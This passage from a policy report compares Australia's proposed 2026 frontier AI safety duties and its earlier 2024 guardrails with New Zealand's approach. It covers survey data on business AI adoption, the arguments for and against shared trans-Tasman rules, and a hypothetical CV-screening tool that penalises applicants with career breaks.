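A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The new AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would fix the institute's main weakness by requiring frontier companies to let it test their models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of doing the work.

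The government also has to decide which companies the rules would cover. It defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A law would need a more exact definition, such as a threshold for computing power or model capability. The industry department asked a similar question about general-purpose models in 2024 but never settled it.

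On the same day, the government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Several commit it only to considering or exploring measures, such as mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time and legal protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create any new duty. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

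The review also asked officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. A separate "failure to prevent" offence could apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. A penalty based on turnover, like the one in New Zealand's Commerce Act, would partly answer this objection. But ministers also want these companies to invest in Australia, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described ministers as walking a tightrope between regulating the companies and attracting their investment.

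Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed law. The delay in reporting it probably would have, because OpenAI reportedly knew about the incident in August but did not report it until September, which is too late to count as rapid reporting. It is less clear whether the access itself would have been a breach. That would depend on how much the law requires companies to do to manage serious risks.

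### How the proposals differ from the 2024 guardrails

The 2024 guardrails mainly covered how organisations use AI in ways that seriously affect people, while the 2026 standards cover the physical infrastructure behind AI and the companies that build the most powerful models.

| | 2024 guardrails | 2026 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Large data centres, companies that train AI in Australia, and frontier AI companies operating there |
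| What the rules would cover | Risk management, testing, human oversight, disclosure and complaints | Energy, water and community effects; security, serious risks and incidents at frontier companies |
| Who would evaluate AI models | Developers, third parties or government bodies (undecided) | The AI Safety Institute, for frontier models |
| Who would receive incident reports | Developers, from the organisations that use their systems | The Australian government, from frontier companies |

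If a small firm bought software to screen job applicants, the guardrails would have given duties to both the firm and its supplier. Under the 2026 standards, the firm would have no duties, and the supplier would have safety duties only if it built frontier models itself. Applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, the new privacy disclosure and any protections that result from the consumer safety priorities.

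The two sets of rules overlap somewhat, because the guardrails also included testing and notification duties for developers of general-purpose models. The November duties revive this part of the proposal for a few large companies, which can afford to comply. The Productivity Commission's warning that economy-wide rules could discourage businesses from using AI therefore applies much less here. But the November duties do little for the people the guardrails were mainly meant to protect, such as job applicants and others subject to automated decisions.

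Australia's influence over frontier companies is also uncertain. Bello y Villarino and Fraser thought it had little, because it is not a major AI power. A company can avoid conditions on training by training its models elsewhere, but to avoid the November duties it would have to stop operating in Australia. Some companies might delay releasing new models there instead. Kwon's support for mandatory reporting suggests that OpenAI, at least, would accept that duty, though independent evaluation and heavy penalties may be harder to agree on.

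### Timetable

By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill for the standards, so the data centre rules, the six duties and the new regulator are all still proposals. In a July press release, the government said it expected the standards "to be legislated" early in 2027, but in his speech Albanese said only that it would aim to bring legislation to Parliament by then. The government had not set a date for introducing the bill when it made the November announcement, though on 25 November Neely still gave early 2027 as its target.

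The details may change before then. The parliamentary committee made more than 40 recommendations in its final report in November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported national data centre standards and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, which would add to data centre owners' costs if the government agreed.

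## Australia as a benchmark for New Zealand, and the case for shared rules

New Zealand officials, lawyers and academics often compare their country's AI policy with Australia's. MBIE looked at how many firms use AI, while most other commentators looked at how Australia regulates it. Australian policy changed so often that some of the comparisons of regulation were soon out of date.

### The adoption gap

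MBIE used Australia to show that New Zealand was slow to take up AI. Its *New Zealand's state of play*, part of the 2025 strategy, reports that 68% of New Zealand's small and medium firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, while 38% of Australian ones were not planning to adopt it. However, the figures come from different surveys that asked different questions.

The New Zealand figure comes from a 2024 survey of business opinion by the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research. The telecommunications company Spark announced it in a press release published by Scoop, *68% Of New Zealand’s Small And Medium Businesses Have No Plans To Adopt AI*. The release also promoted an AI course for Spark's business customers. Spark did not say how many firms were surveyed or define a small or medium business.

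The Australian figure comes from a government tracker. Each month a research company surveys 400 businesses with up to 500 staff, according to the Australian Government's *How we collect data on AI adoption*. Businesses choose the statement that best describes their use of AI, and the options include "We don't intend to implement AI" within the next 12 months and not being aware of how to use it. In the last quarter of 2024, 38% had no plans to adopt AI and another 21% did not know how to use it, according to MLex's *AI adoption by SMEs reveals 'positive trend,' Australian government says* (2025). MBIE's comparison leaves out the 21%.

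A New Zealand firm that did not know how to use AI would probably have said it had no plans for it, since Spark reported lack of understanding as a key barrier. Adding the two Australian groups together gives 59%, which cuts the gap to nine points. But another difference in wording makes Australia look worse. The 38% would include Australian firms that were looking into AI but did not expect to use it within a year, while the 68% would leave out New Zealand firms in the same position because they were already evaluating it. The real gap could therefore be more than nine points, but its size can't be calculated from these two surveys.

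Other surveys show that estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the measure used. The tracker found that 40% of small and medium Australian firms were adopting AI, but the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, based on nearly 7,000 businesses, puts use at around 12% of all firms and 11% of small ones. In New Zealand, the software company MYOB found that 36% of small and medium firms were proactively using AI in 2026 (Bacudo, 2026, *New Zealand SMEs widen AI adoption gap, MYOB finds*). New Zealand could look far ahead if MYOB's figure were compared with the Bureau's.

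A better comparison uses one survey in both countries. Employment Hero's *The NZ SME AI gap* reports that AI is core to the operations of 15% of small and medium firms in New Zealand and 21% in Australia. This suggests that Australia is modestly ahead, though Employment Hero sells human resources software and so has an interest in persuading firms that they are behind. New Zealand is also surveying about 20,000 businesses on their use of AI, according to Scoop's *Business AI Use Covered By New National Survey*. It covers only businesses with six or more employees, so it will leave out many of the smallest firms, which the Australian tracker includes.

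Even a large adoption gap would not show that New Zealand needs lighter rules than Australia. In late 2024, when the tracker produced the 38% figure, the Australian government was proposing mandatory guardrails, while the New Zealand government had promised restraint in regulating AI. Few small firms follow government consultations, so this is weak evidence that regulation helps adoption, but it doesn't suggest that the prospect of regulation held Australian firms back.

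### Australia's rules as a model

In late 2024, before New Zealand had its own guidance for businesses, the law firm Russell McVeagh told local organisations they could draw on Australia's. It described the proposed guardrails and suggested the voluntary standard might be useful, particularly to firms that also operated in Australia. It also told organisations to take account of New Zealand law and te ao Māori, the Māori world view. The advice was sensible but soon out of date, because Australia replaced the standard in October 2025 and dropped the guardrails that December.

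Six weeks later, *Comparing NZ and Australia on AI* (Voight, 2026) still called Australia "guardrails-first" and New Zealand "adoption-first". Voight works for the software company OpenText. The contrast was out of date for private businesses, since both governments by then relied mainly on existing law and voluntary guidance. It was more accurate for government agencies. Australian federal agencies must keep registers of their AI uses, assess the risks and publish transparency statements. New Zealand's agencies have guidance and the Algorithm Charter, a 2020 commitment to transparency, human oversight and the Treaty of Waitangi in their use of algorithms.

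Albanese's announcement of an Office of AI in July 2026 gave New Zealanders a new benchmark. In the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia’s ‘Office of AI’?*, Alistair Knott, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington, argued that New Zealand needed an AI office and could easily build one. The government was already bringing its digital services into a single agency, whose plan takes Australia's Digital Transformation Agency as a model, and was setting up a national centre of AI expertise. Andrew Lensen, the Victoria University researcher who had criticised the 2025 strategy, complained that no major party had a standalone AI policy for the election. Labour published one in September. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that academics again called for a national AI office or institute six days later. They thought a global agreement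 to restrain AI would be hard to secure and wanted New Zealand to focus on oversight at home and a stronger voice abroad.

*New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations* (MacManus, 2026), published on 29 September in The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, made the broadest comparison. MacManus found Australia ahead on social media age limits, online safety, scams, smart glasses and sexual deepfakes. Only sexual deepfakes are mainly an AI issue, so the article is better evidence of New Zealand's general reluctance to regulate technology than of a gap in AI law. Australia had proposed general rules for AI but had not yet passed a law.

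### Arguments for alignment

The most practical argument for shared rules is that a firm selling in both countries could comply once. Voight advises such firms to plan for "dual compliance", but also to base their internal processes on the OECD principles and an international standard for managing AI risk, so that the same processes work in both countries. Firms can therefore get some of the benefit without any change in the law. Common rules would save ordinary businesses little at present, because neither country gives them many duties specific to AI.

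The argument is stronger for frontier companies. New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population, and a company that disliked its rules could delay a product there without losing much. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* describes smaller democracies as steadily building the leverage to set their own terms on AI. New Zealand could gain a lot by adopting the same duties as Australia, even though it would add only a little to Australia's leverage. If OpenAI had to report a serious incident to the Australian government, it could send the same report to New Zealand's with almost no extra work, so it would have little reason to resist the same duty there.

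The two countries may also compete for data centres. Angus Dowell, a doctoral researcher at the University of Auckland, told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand should avoid a "race to the bottom" in which cheaper power and faster consents become its main attractions. Lensen objected to a planned data centre in Southland, saying it would raise power prices, use drinking water and create only a few local jobs. If Australia makes developers pay for new power supply and New Zealand does not, some projects could move to New Zealand to avoid the cost. Similar conditions in both countries would remove that incentive, but New Zealand would lose a way to attract investment.

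Testing is probably the easiest thing to share. Companies offer much the same frontier models in both countries, so an Australian finding that a model can help carry out cyberattacks would be just as useful in New Zealand. Skilled testers are scarce, and New Zealand would struggle to hire enough for its own institute. New Zealand would need an agreement to see Australia's confidential results, and would still have to test some things itself, such as how well a model handles te reo Māori.

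According to MacManus, ministers have repeatedly said they want New Zealand to be a "fast follower" or "smart adopter", which lets Australia or similar countries move first. This can work well for a small country. For example, Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, and a study by its internet regulator later found that more than 80% of underage teenagers were still getting onto the apps. New Zealand can use that finding before it passes its own ban.

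But the fast-follower approach works only if New Zealand acts soon after other countries do. Australia made it a crime to share non-consensual sexual deepfakes in 2024. In New Zealand, a bill from an ACT member of Parliament passed its first reading only in May 2026 and did not become law before the election. The bill is broader than Australia's law but has a lighter maximum penalty, which shows that New Zealand can follow Australia's lead without copying its law. The approach also depends on another country acting first. When Australia dropped the guardrails, New Zealand lost its nearest example of general rules for high-risk AI.

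Aligning with Australia could also meet Shane Reti's test that New Zealand's rules should be no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries. If Australia passes its standards in 2027, New Zealand could adopt similar ones without obviously failing that test.

### Arguments for waiting or differing

Australia's record is the best reason for New Zealand to wait. The Australian government spent more than a year on the guardrails before dropping them, and by August 2026 Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described purpose-built AI regulation as "back on the horizon". Lisa Given, a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that the government had also proposed the digital duty of care, paused it, and then promised to bring it back. If New Zealand had enacted the guardrails in 2025, its firms would now have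 heavier duties than their Australian competitors. New Zealand can avoid this by waiting for an Australian Act instead of copying a proposal, though the argument for delay will be much weaker once Australia passes one.

Some Australian experts also doubt that the new approach is good enough to copy. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney called it "too little, too late". Joel Pearson of the University of New South Wales objected that it would legally require data centres to supply power, but would not require anyone to warn or retrain workers before automating their jobs.

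The cost to small firms is a good argument against copying the 2024 guardrails, but not against copying the 2026 standards, which are aimed at large data centres and AI developers. Small firms also don't seem to oppose regulation in general. In a survey by the accounting software company Xero, 57% of New Zealand's small and medium firms wanted clear regulations and accountability standards from the government, according to iStart's *SMEs believe in AI, but don’t trust themselves to use it*, though they may have wanted clarity more than extra duties. In Australia, low trust was the most common reason small and medium firms gave for not planning to use AI, ahead of cost, according to the Australian Government's *AI adoption insights*.

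New Zealand also has obligations to Māori that Australian rules do not reflect. In July 2026, Waatea News' *Should New Zealand Follow Australia’s Lead on AI?* reported calls for any new framework to include meaningful engagement with Māori on data sovereignty, Indigenous intellectual property and fair access to technology. MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* recognises that Māori knowledge and data are considered taonga, or treasures. Albanese's promise that creators will control AI training on their work is easier to apply to a novelist than to knowledge that an iwi holds collectively and that may have no single creator.

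Questions specific to Māori are a reason for New Zealand to differ from Australia on only some rules. Rules on training data or a data centre's use of water raise many of these questions, while a duty on frontier companies to report incidents raises few. New Zealand could share the reporting duty with Australia and work with Māori to write its own rules on data and water.

New Zealand could also look beyond Australia for a model. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so it addresses a problem that Australia's current proposals leave out. A New Zealand company that wants European customers has to consider that law anyway. In October 2026, interest.co.nz's *NZ's AI rulebook and what Asia is doing differently* drew a comparison with Asia, but approaches vary among Asian governments. South Korea has passed a general AI law, while Singapore has relied largely on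 voluntary frameworks.

### What the trans-Tasman market covers

Australia and New Zealand have one of the closest economic relationships in the world, but their main arrangement for recognising each other's rules was not designed for AI. Under the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, in force since 1 May 1998, goods that can legally be sold in one country can be sold in the other, and people registered in an occupation in one country can register in the equivalent occupation in the other, according to MBIE's *Closer Economic Relations with Australia and the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement*. The long title of New Zealand's *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Act 1997* limits the Act's scope to standards "regarding goods and occupations".

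MBIE's *Information for New Zealand Policy Advisors* explains that the Act overrides New Zealand's requirements for goods at the point of sale, unless a law is excluded or exempt. A security camera with built-in facial recognition is a good, so a shop in Auckland could generally sell one that met Australia's requirements, though the buyer would still have to follow New Zealand privacy law when using it. A subscription to AI software over the internet is a service, so the arrangement almost certainly does not cover it. The rules on occupations don't cover AI developers, because neither country registers them and the rules apply only where both countries require people to register before they can practise, according to MBIE's *Overview of the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement*.

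The governments could extend mutual recognition to AI services, but Australia would have good reason to refuse while New Zealand's rules were weaker. If Australia accepted any AI service that was legal in New Zealand, a company could avoid Australian duties by basing itself in New Zealand. New Zealand would probably have to adopt similar rules first.

The two governments have made few public commitments to share AI rules. In *Australia-New Zealand Leaders' Meeting 2025*, Albanese and Luxon (2025) welcomed coordination on "responsibly lifting" AI adoption while managing its risks. In *Australia-New Zealand Leaders' Meeting 2026*, Albanese and Luxon (2026) reaffirmed the aim of a single market in which differing regulations create no significant barriers. They also supported "targeted and proportionate" security and safety measures for AI, but did not promise common rules. They met on 6 June,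 five weeks before Albanese announced the binding standards.

The two governments have been more specific in areas other than AI. In 2025 the prime ministers began work on recognising each other's digital identity services, which shows that mutual recognition can extend beyond goods and occupations. That September the Australian Treasury (2025) described a report on shared standards for batteries and electric vehicle chargers. Business leaders have almost asked for something similar on AI. At their 2025 forum they explored how to harmonise data regulations and embrace technologies such as AI, according to the Business Council of Australia's *Australia and New Zealand Leadership Forum concludes with firm commitment* (2025). Labour's election promise to align AI standards with Australia went further, but Labour is unlikely to form the next government.

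### A CV-screening tool sold in both countries

Suppose a Wellington company sells software that scores CVs, and a retailer uses it to choose whom to interview in Auckland and Brisbane. The company builds the tool by adapting an American developer's frontier model with records of people the retailer has hired. Few of them had taken long career breaks, so the tool marks down applicants who have. This disadvantages women who stopped work to raise children, even though the tool doesn't use applicants' sex to score them.

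| Rules | Software company | Retailer | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand law | Needs a lawful purpose for using personal records and reasonable grounds for its claims about the tool | Must take reasonable steps to check the accuracy of inferences about applicants, and must not discriminate | Can complain about privacy or discrimination, but may not know about the software |
| 2024 guardrails, had they passed | Would have had to test the tool, record its data sources and show compliance before release | Would have had to train staff, monitor the tool and tell applicants about it | Could have used the retailer's complaints process |
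| Australian law from 10 December 2026 | Must follow existing privacy and consumer law | Must follow privacy and discrimination law, and probably disclose the software in its privacy policy | Can find the disclosure and complain under existing law |
| Proposed 2026 standards | No duties unless it builds frontier models or trains AI in Australia | No new duties | No new protection |

In New Zealand, an unsuccessful applicant might have a good discrimination case but no reason to bring it, because she may not know about the software and cannot see how it scored other applicants. The software company could breach the Fair Trading Act if it told the retailer that its product was free of bias without having tested it. A penalty might deter other suppliers but would not get the applicant an interview.

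The guardrails would have given her a better chance. The tool would have counted as high-risk, and a pre-release test comparing men's and women's scores might have found the problem. The company would probably have sold the corrected version in New Zealand too, since maintaining a worse one would have made little sense. Applicants in Auckland could therefore have gained from the testing even without a New Zealand law. But they would not have gained the right to be told about the software or to use a complaints process, because those duties would have applied only to the retailer's hiring in Australia.

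Under Australia's new privacy disclosure rule, the applicant in Brisbane will get slightly more information than the one in Auckland, but she won't learn from the retailer's policy that the tool penalises career breaks. Neely notes that the rule applies only to organisations covered by the Privacy Act, which excludes many small Australian businesses.

The proposed 2026 standards appear to help neither applicant. They might apply to the American developer, but an unfair score in a retailer's hiring system is unlikely to count as a serious risk or a reportable incident.

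To help these applicants by matching Australia, New Zealand would have to copy the privacy disclosure rule. It could improve on that rule by requiring employers to tell applicants directly, as the guardrails would have. The retailer could then send the same notice in Auckland and Brisbane, because Australian law allows it to tell applicants more than the required minimum.
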